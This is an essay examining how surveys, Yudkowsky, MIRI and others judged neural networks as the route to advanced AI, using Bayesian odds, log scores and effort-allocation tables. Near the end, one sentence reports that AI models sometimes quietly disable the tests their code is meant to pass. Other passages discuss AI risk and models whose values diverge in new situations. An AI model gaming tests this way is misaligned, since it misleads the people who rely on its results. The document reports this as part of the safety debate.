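Publications show what researchers work on, which may differ from what they say in surveys. In 2019 Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* analysed the words in the abstracts of AI papers from a large online archive. She found a shift from hand-written knowledge to machine learning around the turn of the century. Researchers then used several learning methods, including Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, and neural networks became the most common in the early 2010s. Her analysis gives only a rough order of events, because the archive held relatively few AI papers from the early 2000s and researchers often filed work on vision or learning under other headings.

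An outsider who followed such trends would have had good reason to accept the first level by about 2005. The trend came too late to help much with the second level, a neural network, because the number of papers rose after networks had started winning contests. Popularity also does not show what a method's users expect of it. Most people who used support vector machines, for example, were not trying to build a general AI.

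Citation totals lag even further behind. Müller and Bostrom chose their most-cited authors by citations in "all years", which favours people whose main work was already old in 2013. Many of these researchers had made their names with other methods, on much slower computers.

### How well had the field judged its own methods?

An outsider deciding whether to defer to AI researchers could also have looked at their track record. Muehlhauser's (2016) review of old AI forecasts, written for Open Philanthropy, includes several relevant cases, though he was studying predicted dates and did not count how often researchers had backed the wrong method.

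Computer chess is the clearest case of the field misjudging a method it favoured. Early AI researchers thought that a program that mastered chess would capture the core of human intellect. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the winning program could do little besides play chess.

Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, are a less clear case. One was saving the computer company DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about useful narrow products rather than human-level AI. In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers warned colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter".

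The field made the opposite mistake with neural networks. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's account that their funding fell to almost nothing after *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Slow computers would have limited progress anyway, but with so little funding, researchers also had few chances to learn what neural networks could do.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged the routes to advanced AI more carefully in 1963. He expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, which searches for solutions using rules of thumb. He thought simulated nerve networks had a long-range future but would produce few spectacular results in that time, partly because the largest had a few thousand cells and he estimated that the brain had ten billion. Two years earlier, he had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new kind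 of machine, in which groups of components shared each function and no single component had an easily described job. This description fits modern neural networks quite well, and he was right not to expect them soon.

Deferring to the experts had drawbacks in this period. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a harsh critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser thinks it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, and reports that AI researchers hardly answered it. He admits he can't know whether he would have found it convincing at the time.

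These cases are too few to estimate an error rate. They also make the field look worse than it was, because no method of the time could have produced general AI, so any method researchers favoured would have disappointed. The record gave an outsider reason to distrust strong agreement on any single method, but no particular reason to switch to neural networks.

Collections of individual forecasts are a poor substitute for polls of the field. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from the futurists around mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, including the one in which Legg widened his range of dates. A safety thinker who consulted such a collection would have found that some of the opinions in it came from friends.

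### The 2025 survey

In the survey for AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 53% were in North America. Companies train the largest models, so people with the most experience of scaling were probably a minority of the respondents.

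This 76% and the 39.6% from 2013 come from different questions, so they don't show that researchers lost faith in neural networks. In 2013 researchers named approaches that might contribute, and in 2025 they judged whether scaling up current approaches would be enough. Someone could have named neural networks in 2013 and answered "unlikely" in 2025 without changing their mind. The later survey is about the third and fourth levels, and a researcher who expects AGI to need a new kind of neural network would count among the 76%.

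### What a deferential outsider would have believed

In 2008, no available survey had asked AI researchers which approach would lead to advanced AI. The AI@50 votes suggested that human-level AI was more than 50 years away, if it was possible at all. An outsider could have consulted the work of specialists in general AI, such as Pennachin and Goertzel. Their *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to a 2007 book, sorted approaches into eight kinds, one of which was neural networks. Giving each kind an equal chance of being the main route would put neural networks at 12.5%. The AGI-09 survey, conducted in early 2009, suggests that many specialists would have shifted some of that probability to designs combining several approaches. A 5 to 10% chance for neural networks as the main route therefore seems a fair reading of expert opinion in 2008. Yudkowsky's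 low opinion of them that year was not unusual, though most experts would probably have given them a larger supporting role than he did.

By mid-2013 the outsider would have rated networks more highly. Networks had almost twice as many ticks as logic-based systems, and only three of the 17 options had more. But the 67 people who ticked networks account for only about 8% of the roughly 800 ticks. An outsider who divided each person's confidence equally among their choices would have reached a similar figure. The highest possible estimate was about 40%, which assumes that everyone who ticked networks was certain they would be the main route. The outsider would most likely have concluded that networks would be one important part of a larger system, which is close to how Bostrom treated them in *Superintelligence* a year later.

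Müller and Bostrom sent out their first questionnaires in November 2012, weeks after Krizhevsky's network won the ImageNet contest. Most of the philosophers and general-AI enthusiasts who gave two-thirds of the answers had probably not yet taken in that result.

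## What participants said later, checked against the record

Surveys show roughly what the field thought, but not what any one safety writer expected. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for the different routes, so people who argue about his views often rely on what he, his colleagues and his readers have said since deep learning succeeded. These statements need the same care as the recollections in the Nixon study, though an admission that makes the speaker look worse is more credible than a flattering memory.

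### What Yudkowsky has admitted

On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers would not get all the way to AGI, but that "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

A critic on LessWrong cited the interview as proof that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks wouldn't work. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has followed Yudkowsky's writing since about 2003, rightly asked which neural networks the critic meant. Google published the transformer in 2017, so Yudkowsky was describing an opinion he held after that year. He had underestimated how much one kind of network would improve if developers kept enlarging it, which is a mistake about the third and fourth levels of specificity. The interview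 is weak evidence of what he thought of neural networks in 2008.

A MIRI staff member made a broader admission in about 2021. Another LessWrong user had written that MIRI bet heavily against neural networks and lost. The staff member called this "straightforwardly true" in two ways:

- Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky did not predict that neural networks would be a big deal. He expected "neither-GOFAI-nor-connectionist" approaches to reach milestones such as solving Go.
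- MIRI thought systems built by deep learning could not be aligned, so it bet on finding approaches that could. It expected this to fail but thought the potential benefit was worth the attempt.

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts support most of the first point. He refused to choose between logic and neural networks, and he showed little enthusiasm for either. The posts people usually quote contain no forecast about Go, so that detail depends on the staff member's memory. The expectation would still have been sensible, because Monte Carlo tree search, which is neither hand-written logic nor a neural network, produced most of the progress in Go between 2006 and 2013. AlphaGo then combined tree search with neural networks, so the expectation was about half right.

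Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion that October, supports the second point. One participant says that the easiest and fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but that someone who had safety in mind from the start would build something very different, because a safety-critical system needs guarantees about its behaviour. So at least one person in MIRI's strategy discussions was already separating the most likely route from the safest one, eight years before the staff member's comment. But a "kluge" of many algorithms is a hybrid, so even this speaker did not predict a single large network.

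### What he expected instead

Yudkowsky's critics and defenders both tend to describe his views as more consistent than they were. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, wrote in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a post asking for donations, that for as long as he had known Yudkowsky and followed his work, Yudkowsky had been "fairly agnostic" about how AGI would be built. Sabien remembered him giving opinions on particular methods with a casual shrug, and granted that some of his guesses turned out wrong. (He also argued that the route had never been a crux for MIRI.)

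The early texts don't fit this description. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that people would have to program thought by hand, and in 2000 he announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. Sabien may not have had those years in mind, since he mentions finding MIRI's arguments compelling in 2015. His description fits 2008 better, although the sarcasm about training a chess player was more than a shrug. It also fits a 2010 discussion in which, according to a LessWrong user who went back to it, Yudkowsky had a chance to say that the machine learning of the time could not produce AGI even with a smarter approach, but seemed to back away from doing so.

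Some of the critics' descriptions also conflict with the record. Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for the magazine *Asterisk*. In a passage quoted under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, she writes that the models in Yudkowsky's old posts were hand-coded, each with its own architecture. Several were not, including the backpropagation networks and Google's Arabic translator. The record better supports her statement that he doubted neural networks for years, as most AI researchers did, and later admitted the mistake.

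Another critic claimed that Yudkowsky believed in this period that AGI could come only from an architecture its builders understood well. But in the "nightmare scenario" in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk, people build AGI without that understanding.

### The Facebook exchanges

The clearest example of an unreliable memory comes from Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote several times that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI in the mid-2010s. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, she said he had told a Facebook group around 2015 or 2016 that deep learning was not the "royal road" to AGI, and that he had thought symbolic approaches were more likely to get there. Elsewhere she dated the exchange to around 2017, and once said she remembered it vividly.

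Bouchard's claim would have been damaging if true. By 2016 deep learning had beaten other approaches at image recognition, speech recognition and Go, so a preference for symbolic AI would have been much harder to defend than in 2008. Yudkowsky would also have been reversing his 2008 verdict on GOFAI. One forum member quoted that verdict and called the claim made up. Bouchard replied that she remembered him saying it, and that he might have changed his mind after 2008 or might not have counted all symbolic AI as GOFAI. Someone else asked her to find the post, and agreed that it would count against his forecasting record if he had said this.

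On 18 January 2026 Bouchard added corrections to her old comments, having found the Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger of MIRI from about 2016 to 2018. She wrote that she had misremembered "some important details", told readers to treat her recollections as unreliable, and linked to a fuller account of what she had found. In some places she also struck out the original claim.

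The correction removes the only evidence that Yudkowsky preferred symbolic AI in those years. It doesn't show that he was enthusiastic about deep learning, since he could have doubted both. The mistake may have started with the term "good old-fashioned AI". Another forum member pointed out that people use it for anything from logical deduction alone to every method except deep learning, which would include probabilistic programs, support vector machines and evolutionary methods. Someone who heard "not deep learning" could easily remember it years later as "symbolic AI".

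A LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's change of mind contains nearly the same memory, including the phrase "royal road". Its author was more careful, and said the part about symbolic AI was less clear than the rest. The wording is so similar that Bouchard may well have written this post too, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Bouchard deserves credit for checking, which few people in these arguments have done. A month earlier, in a December 2025 post in her running thread, *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard, 2023), she had also checked the belief that LessWrong warned about covid unusually early against the dates of its posts. The best-known warning appeared on 28 February 2020, three days after America's public health agency had told people to prepare. Some people replied by citing worried comments posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2020, and others said that the real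 achievement had been acting on the risk. One reader asked for a similar audit of claims to have predicted the progress from scaling up AI.

Bouchard also complained that Yudkowsky had never explained when or why he changed his mind about deep learning. Yudkowsky admitted the error to Fridman but gave no date or explanation. LessWrong users have suggested that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 changed his mind, and one had heard from someone who worked at MIRI that it surprised him. That is hearsay, but it fits what he published soon afterwards. In October 2017 he wrote a short essay arguing that AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned Go without any human games, supported his side of the debate with Hanson. By then he was clearly taking neural networks seriously, whatever he thought of their chances of reaching AGI.

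### Was the mistake only about timing?

In the best-known defence of Yudkowsky, Gwern wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, and that his main objection was that nobody could see inside them well enough to make them safe. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky's mistake was about timing, and Gwern himself and nearly everyone on LessWrong who had looked at neural networks made it too. Gwern was interested in them in 2008 because he found the argument from the brain obviously correct, but they seemed "a colossally long way away". He jokes that even Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's work tirelessly, had nothing better to show than winning a contest on simple handwritten digits.

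In a 1998 message, Yudkowsky called connectionism flat wrong, which contradicts the word "never". Gwern began following him about five years later. Yudkowsky did raise the safety objection in 2008, but it was not always the main one. The 2002 theory and the 2008 joke about chess were both about what networks could do, not whether they would be safe.

Gwern's memory of how neural networks looked in 2008 is partly right. Schmidhuber's group had even less to show then than he remembers, because it only started winning handwriting contests in 2009. Other groups had more, including TD-Gammon, the cheque reader and the first deep belief networks. None of this looked much like general intelligence, so the low opinion of neural networks was understandable.

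Another LessWrong user, however, remembers watching a lecture that Hinton gave at Google in 2007 and thinking the method he presented was the first real leap in decades. That memory is wrong in the opposite direction. The user says the method "basically solved" handwriting recognition, but it had only slightly improved on a support vector machine.

Even if every detail of Gwern's account were right, being wrong about "only the timing" would be a bigger mistake than it sounds. Forecasting the route means forecasting which approach will arrive first, so someone who expects neural networks too late will also underestimate their chance of arriving first. Suppose a forecaster gives networks a 1% chance of producing AGI in any given year, and all other routes together a 4% chance. The forecaster agrees that networks will work eventually, but expects something else to come first, because the probability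 that networks do is only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If networks really had a 6% chance each year, that probability would be 6/(6 + 4), or 60%.

Gwern changed his mind earlier than most. In 2020, after OpenAI published GPT-3, he argued in his essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" that large networks would keep gaining broader abilities as developers gave them more data and computing power, without a fundamentally new design. According to one listener, Yudkowsky told Fridman that Gwern had been more correct than Yudkowsky himself. Gwern says he was following the deep learning literature more closely, collecting examples of what scale could do, and asking whether each result favoured optimists such as Moravec and Cannell or their critics. He doesn't claim any special immunity to groupthink.

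A reasonable observer could have used this method in any year, but in 2008 it would have given a different answer, because the strongest evidence for scaling appeared between 2017 and 2020.

A self-described "connectivist" on LessWrong places a similar change of mind between 2010 and 2014, when it became clear to them that gradient descent did not get stuck in bad local minima if the network was large enough. The dates are plausible, since the best evidence on that point came out in 2014. The same person argues that MIRI's safety reasons for preferring other paradigms are no excuse if no other paradigm ever had a chance. But the success of neural networks does not show that every alternative was hopeless, because nobody has tried the others with the same money and computing power.

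### Garfinkel's assessment and the replies

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, published a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasting record. He mainly wanted to know how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk, but part of his case concerned Yudkowsky's ideas about how advanced AI would be built. He pointed out that nobody had built anything significant on Yudkowsky's 2002 theory of general intelligence, and that nothing suggested it was a promising approach that was merely slower than deep learning.

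Gwern replied that it was a mistake to call the theory wrong because deep learning looks different. He said that MIRI wanted designs people could prove safe, and that the problems it discussed remain unsolved. Garfinkel has the stronger argument. Gwern's reply is a fair defence of some of MIRI's later work but a poor defence of the 2002 chapter, which proposed a design for a mind as well as raising problems.

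Garfinkel also had the impression that Yudkowsky thought logical and Bayesian methods were both safer and more powerful than deep learning. He said he might be mistaken and asked Gwern for links. The texts only partly support this impression. Yudkowsky expected a carefully designed mind to work where a plain network would not, but he was scathing about logic-based systems from 2002 onwards.

Gwern went further and argued that deep learning had vindicated Yudkowsky against Hanson. In his account, programs a few dozen lines long now solve problems in many fields, small changes to them make large differences in ability, and vastly more computing power drives the progress. He called this a short description of what Yudkowsky had expected. The point about small changes matches what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about humans and chimpanzees. The point about simple programs fits his 2008 emphasis on a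 few deep insights but contradicts his 2002 theory. The point about computing power is the reverse of his 2008 guess that a desktop computer might be enough. Garfinkel thought that Hanson had come closer on computing power and data, but admitted that Hanson had been too hopeful about Cyc and systems with many separate modules.

Other replies questioned the method. One commenter objected that Garfinkel's clearest examples were more than twenty years old and that Yudkowsky had disavowed them. That is a good reason not to judge Yudkowsky's views in 2022 by his plans from 2000, but those plans are still evidence of what early safety thinkers expected. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that hindsight makes it hard to see how badly others would have done in Yudkowsky's place. Garfinkel answered that an original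 thinker need not be a well-calibrated one. Garfinkel's distinction matters more for the choice between routes, because someone can be among the first to see that AI might be dangerous without having special insight into how people will build it.

Garfinkel said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked, and he later regretted not explaining how he chose them. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, formed the impression that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and used the cases that came to mind first. So his review can show that particular forecasts failed, but not how often Yudkowsky's forecasts failed overall.

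Nobody can calculate that rate for the private predictions either. Sabien reports that people at MIRI seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimate the chance that one of their own projects will work, but outsiders would need the numbers to judge. Yudkowsky has written that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others slowly reach positions that "you jumped ahead of 6 years earlier". A commenter under Garfinkel's review noted that Yudkowsky did not say in public what those positions were. But he told Fridman that transformers had gone further than he expected.

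## How much weight deep learning deserved in 2001, 2008 and 2014

Yudkowsky has admitted that he expected too little of neural networks, but we can't infer from this how much he should have expected. An observer at the time would have had to combine evidence from the brain, hardware trends, laboratory results and expert opinion into one probability, and revise it as new results came in.

### Revising a probability

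For this purpose Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds(N | E) = odds(N) × P(E | N) / P(E | not N)

N is the claim that neural networks are the main route to advanced AI, and E is new evidence. The odds of N are P(N) / (1 − P(N)), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely E is if N is true than if N is false.

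Suppose an observer in 2008 gives neural networks a 20% chance of being the route to advanced AI. That is more than the 5 to 10% that expert opinion supported that year, but less than the 32% of the imaginary observer of 2005. Between 2009 and 2013, networks greatly improve speech recognition, win the ImageNet contest and learn Atari games from the screen. The observer thinks such a run of successes had a 40% chance if networks are the route and a 10% chance if they are not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:4, so the observer should now give networks 50%.

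The 40% is well below 100% because networks could have been the right route even if the evidence for this had not appeared until 2020. The 10% is above zero because a method can win contests without leading to general intelligence, as Deep Blue's did. Both figures are disputable, so the table shows the result for other starting points and likelihood ratios.

| Probability in 2008 | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 |
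|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 35% | 52% | 68% | 84% |

Whether networks had become more likely than not by 2014 depends on the starting estimate and how strongly the new results favoured them. Someone who started at 5% would have reached even odds only if they thought the results were 19 times as likely if networks were the route to advanced AI as if they were not. But anyone who thought the results were even twice as likely should have raised their estimate by about half or more. Only someone who thought networks were just as likely to win these contests either way could have left their estimate unchanged. Bostrom's treatment of networks in 2014 as one technique among many is therefore harder to defend than Yudkowsky's scepticism in 2008.

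Deep learning's successes were not independent evidence, so their likelihood ratios should not be multiplied together as if they were. If traffic signs, telephone speech and ImageNet each had a ratio of 2 and were independent, their combined ratio would be 8. But all three successes came from training larger networks on faster chips, so someone who had seen this approach work in 2011 should have been less surprised when it worked again in 2012. Successes by rival approaches also count, so Watson's quiz victory would halve the odds that neural networks were the route to advanced AI if it was half as likely in that case as otherwise.

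### The cost of a low estimate

The logarithmic score measures how badly a forecaster did. It is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better and each halving of p adds one bit. Nobody knows yet what will first reach AGI, so scoring these forecasts requires a substitute for the final outcome. The obvious substitute is that neural networks lead the field in 2026. On that basis, a forecaster who gave them 10% scores 3.3 bits and one who gave them 35% scores 1.5, a difference of about 1.8 bits.

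If another route had won, though, the forecaster who said 10% would have done better by log₂(90/65), or about 0.5 bits. Let q be the probability that the evidence of the time really supported. In advance, 35% was the better estimate only if

1.81q > 0.47(1 − q)

which means that q had to be above about 21%. A critic who points to the lost 1.8 bits without showing that the evidence justified more than 21% is just committing outcome bias with a formula.

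### Estimates for the three dates

In 2001 the observer might have started by giving the six routes equal odds, which puts neural networks at 17%, though that figure depends on how one divides the field. TD-Gammon, the cheque reader and Moravec's report that learning was replacing hand-coding were reasons to raise the estimate. Deep Blue and the lack of any trained network that could do more than one kind of job were reasons to lower it. These reasons roughly cancel, so about 15% seems fair.

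By 2008 hand-written logic looked less promising, so some of its weight could move to methods that learn. Probabilistic methods deserved the largest part of that weight after their successes with driverless cars, speech and translation. But none of those systems was a general Bayesian agent, and deep belief networks had given researchers a way to train many layers, so it was reasonable to raise deep learning's weight modestly, to 20%. By the end of 2014, its results in vision, speech, Atari games and translation justified about 50%.

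The fuller forecast also includes end-to-end training at very large scale and training by text prediction:

| End of | Neural networks | Very large end-to-end training, if networks | Text prediction, if both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 15% | 25% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2008 | 20% | 30% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 2014 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 6% |

These are rough judgements. Someone could reasonably have given neural networks 10% or 30% in 2008, and anything from a third to two-thirds in 2014. But the last column stays small under any reasonable estimate, so even someone who had followed the field closely should have been surprised when a text predictor turned out to be the most general system anyone had built.

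### The case for more weight

The best argument for a higher estimate combines facts that people usually discussed separately. The brain is a network that learns, so at least one such network can be generally intelligent. Computers were on course to become a thousand times more powerful within ten to twenty years, and neural networks were one of the few approaches with an obvious use for the extra power. Performance had usually improved when researchers tried larger networks or more data. The ImageNet win of 2012 extended this pattern to ordinary photographs.

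On this view, decades of disappointing results prove little, because the networks of the time were too small to be a fair test. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, more than a billion times as many as LeNet-5 had weights. That gap is so large that the differences between a synapse and a weight hardly matter.

Gwern adds in *scaling hypothesis* that forecasters like Moravec expected computing to be cheap enough for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s, and that these dates were holding up. In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, he said the timing might fit because Moravec had assumed that AI researchers would not get supercomputers until their methods had already succeeded. Progress would therefore have to wait until a student could afford enough computing power, as Krizhevsky could with his two graphics cards.

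In the same discussion, Gwern argued that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted a theory he attributed to Schmidhuber, Moravec, Sutskever and a few others. But Moravec preferred other methods, and Schmidhuber did not bet on neural networks alone. An observer in 2001 would have had to accept Moravec's dates, ignore his opinion of deep learning, and take that method from somebody else. Legg combined the dates and the method in roughly this way in 2009, which suggests it was possible but not easy.

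### The case against more weight

A sceptic in 2008 could reply that supporters of neural networks had been making promises for decades, and that supporters of any failed method could blame slow computers. The successes that impressed the public, from Deep Blue to driverless cars, came mainly from other methods, and few experts thought networks were the main route to advanced AI. Improvements with size had been seen only on particular tasks and over limited ranges, so nobody could tell whether another thousandfold increase would lead towards general intelligence or just make networks better at reading digits.

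Gwern himself calls the scaling hypothesis unpopular and "difficult to prove in advance", and the behaviour of large companies up to 2020 supports him. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI, a much smaller organisation, built GPT-3. The computing cost about $5 million, according to a LessWrong post from that summer. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so any of them could have paid for it with about a four-thousandth of that budget.

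Gwern's explanation was that OpenAI believed in scale and its rivals did not. He thought that Google's AI group was too focused on products and that DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain's abilities one module at a time. He was judging from outside, and either group might have had unpublished work. But cost can't explain why nobody else had released such a model. If leading laboratories still doubted the third and fourth levels of specificity in 2020, with twelve more years of evidence, an observer in 2008 could hardly have been confident of them.

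Gwern also asked whether people who doubted deep learning were wrong for good reasons, like the Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year. The Greeks saw no shift because the stars are much farther away than they imagined, and astronomers did not measure one until the 1830s. Similarly, a sceptic in 2001 could have argued that if neural networks led to general intelligence, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

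The sceptic had less excuse than the Greeks, who had no good way to measure the distance to the stars. Anybody in 2001 could compare the size of LeNet-5 with that of a brain, and Claude Shannon had made much the same comparison in 1963. The sceptic still had good reason to doubt that larger networks would work, but no good reason to treat the failure of tiny ones as a serious test.

For the second level, a neural network, the case for more weight was about as strong as the sceptic's in 2008 and clearly stronger by 2014. For the third, large-scale training, the sceptic had the stronger case until about 2012. For the fourth, text prediction, the sceptic still had the stronger case at the end of 2014.

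### Where the evidence conflicts

Most experts judged the future by their experience of slow machines, although hardware trends suggested that the coming decades would differ greatly from the past. An observer should have listened to them about what existing methods could do, but relied on them less about what those methods would do with a thousand times more computing power. If experts were pessimistic because neural networks had disappointed them, an observer who lowered the estimate of deep learning's chances once for the disappointments and again for the pessimism would have counted the same evidence twice.

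Theorems about local minima and overfitting made large networks look unpromising, but LeCun's networks had trained without much trouble. The experiments deserved more weight because the theorems did not establish how often the worst case would arise.

The hardest conflict was between current performance and rate of improvement. Suppose a hybrid system scores 70 on a test of general ability and gains 2 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, while a neural network scores 40 and gains 10. The network catches up after 3.75 tenfold increases, which takes about 19 years if computing power grows a thousandfold every 15 years. The hybrid is therefore the better choice for a five-year forecast, and the network for a thirty-year one. But nobody in 2008 had such a test, and a sceptic could reasonably expect the network's gains to level off long before it caught up.

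### Would a better estimate have changed anything?

MIRI's defenders say that giving deep learning more weight would have changed little. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien calls the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning a "non-crucial sidebar" to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. He reasons that a system able to end all wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe however people built it. He thinks it is far easier to create such a system that does not care about people than one that does. He compares this to a game against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, in which a spectator can't predict Stockfish's moves but can be confident that it will win.

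Clara Collier thinks the details of how AI is built matter. In *More Was Possible*, her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, she points out that the technology is completely different from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet his conclusions have not changed. She asks why, if the architecture is unimportant, the book devotes a chapter to how developers "grow" modern AI instead of designing it. She also suggests that growing an AI could make it safer in some ways. Today's most capable models learn from human-written text, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and when these models have behaved badly, their motives have not seemed very alien.

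*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a MIRI researcher, answers that the book discusses current systems partly because readers know them and partly because they show how little developers understand about what they build. The reply also denies that current techniques have solved the problem, noting that models sometimes quietly disable the tests their code is supposed to pass. But it grants that parts of the problem look different than they did 15 years earlier. People once worried about an AI that had nearly all of our values but lacked, say, a love of music. The newer worry is that a model's values will look roughly right in training and turn out very different in new situations.

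Nate Soares gave the route an even larger role on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He called the fact that developers grow AIs rather than craft them the "very most basic argument" for the danger. This need not contradict Sabien, who also says that growing AIs makes the problem worse, but it makes the route hard to treat as a side issue.

Sabien is right that someone could have worried about advanced AI without knowing how people would build it, but what to do about the risk is a separate question. Suppose that a carefully designed AI would lead to disaster 80% of the time and a grown one 95% of the time. Both risks are intolerable, but the designed one is four times as likely to turn out well, so the choice between them could matter a great deal. Sabien allows for this when he says that the architecture matters insofar as a particular one might make reliable alignment possible at all. MIRI's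 search for alternatives to deep learning depended on that possibility.

MIRI's current policy proposal also depends on which paradigm produces advanced AI. Collier reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Monitoring makes sense because companies train the leading models on tens of thousands of chips, but it would achieve little if a mind as formidable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, as Yudkowsky guessed that year. Safety thinkers who had given more weight to large networks could have begun studying controls on computing power much earlier.

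Collier's point about human text would have been harder to anticipate. It depends on the fourth level, and a reasonable observer in 2008 would have given that level a probability of about 1%. Giving neural networks a higher probability would not by itself have led anyone to study what a model learns about human values from reading.

### A safety group working on the systems of 2010

In the 2020 LessWrong discussion that included Gwern's remarks, another commenter wondered whether a tiny safety organisation, set up around 2010 to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs, would have achieved more than MIRI did. Much of its work would have led nowhere, but early concrete results might have attracted people and money, which the organisation could have moved to deep learning once neural networks began to outperform other methods.

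*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that lessons from current models are relevant to more powerful ones if the later systems are, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of the earlier ones. That was far less true of the systems available in 2010. Support vector machines, hidden Markov models and hybrid systems like Watson were all respectable choices then, and today's leading models are not larger versions of any of them. Even a group that chose deep belief networks would have seen researchers abandon layer-by-layer training within a few years.

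Some research from the time nevertheless carried over to deep learning. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas published experiments in which people taught a program to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves it predicted would get the most approval. Knox and Stone did not need to know which kind of learner would succeed to develop this basic idea. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did something similar with neural networks. They asked people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, trained a network to predict the answers, and used those predictions as the reward for training another network. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

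Other useful work did depend on choosing networks. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues adjusted an image's pixels step by step to find the image that made a chosen unit in a deep network respond most strongly. Researchers later used the same idea to study much larger image networks. A safety group that considered networks a serious possibility could have worked on such tools from the beginning, but one studying support vector machines would have had no similar units to examine.

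Someone replied to the commenter that the group could also have collected data and built standard tests. ImageNet, which began in 2009, stayed useful for years while the methods people tried on it changed completely. In 2020, the person who replied could find only a couple of datasets of human preferences, although nearly every plan for aligning AI requires predicting what people want. A dataset of this kind would have been valuable for almost any approach to AI that involves learning.

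The commenter also saw several dangers. If the group had committed to the methods of 2010, other researchers might have laughed at it by 2015, or it might have been too slow to switch. A lot of early funding could also have let established scientists take over the field. The commenter believed this had happened in nanotechnology, where academics and industry pushed aside Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, and spent federal money on ordinary materials science. Ridicule seems the least serious of these risks, because Hinton's group worked on deep belief networks and then won ImageNet with a different kind of network.

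The group would probably have brought some useful results forward by a few years. That would have been a modest gain over MIRI's theoretical work, but a small organisation could hardly have hoped for much more in 2010. The group would not have solved the problem, and it could not have studied dangers that appear only in very capable systems. *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly says that research on today's models is relevant but may be insufficient.

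### Dividing the work between routes

The imaginary researcher of 2008 had to choose one subject. An organisation with ten researchers could divide its effort, and should do so if the tenth person on a subject adds less than the first. One simple assumption is that the benefit grows with the square root of the number of people. The organisation then maximises

p₁g₁√x + p₂g₂√(1 − x)

where x is the share of effort on explicit Bayesian agents, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that Bayesian agents or neural networks arrive first, and g₁ and g₂ are the reductions in risk, in percentage points, if the whole team works on the route that does. The best plan divides people in the ratio (p₁g₁)² to (p₂g₂)². With the researcher's original figures, pg was 1.0 for Bayesian agents and 0.5 for networks, so eight people should study Bayesian agents and two should study networks.

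The next table keeps Bayesian agents at 1.0 and varies both the probability of networks and the usefulness of studying them early.

| Probability of networks | Work on them lowers the risk by 1 point | By 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of effort | 8% of effort |
| 35% | 11% of effort | 52% of effort |

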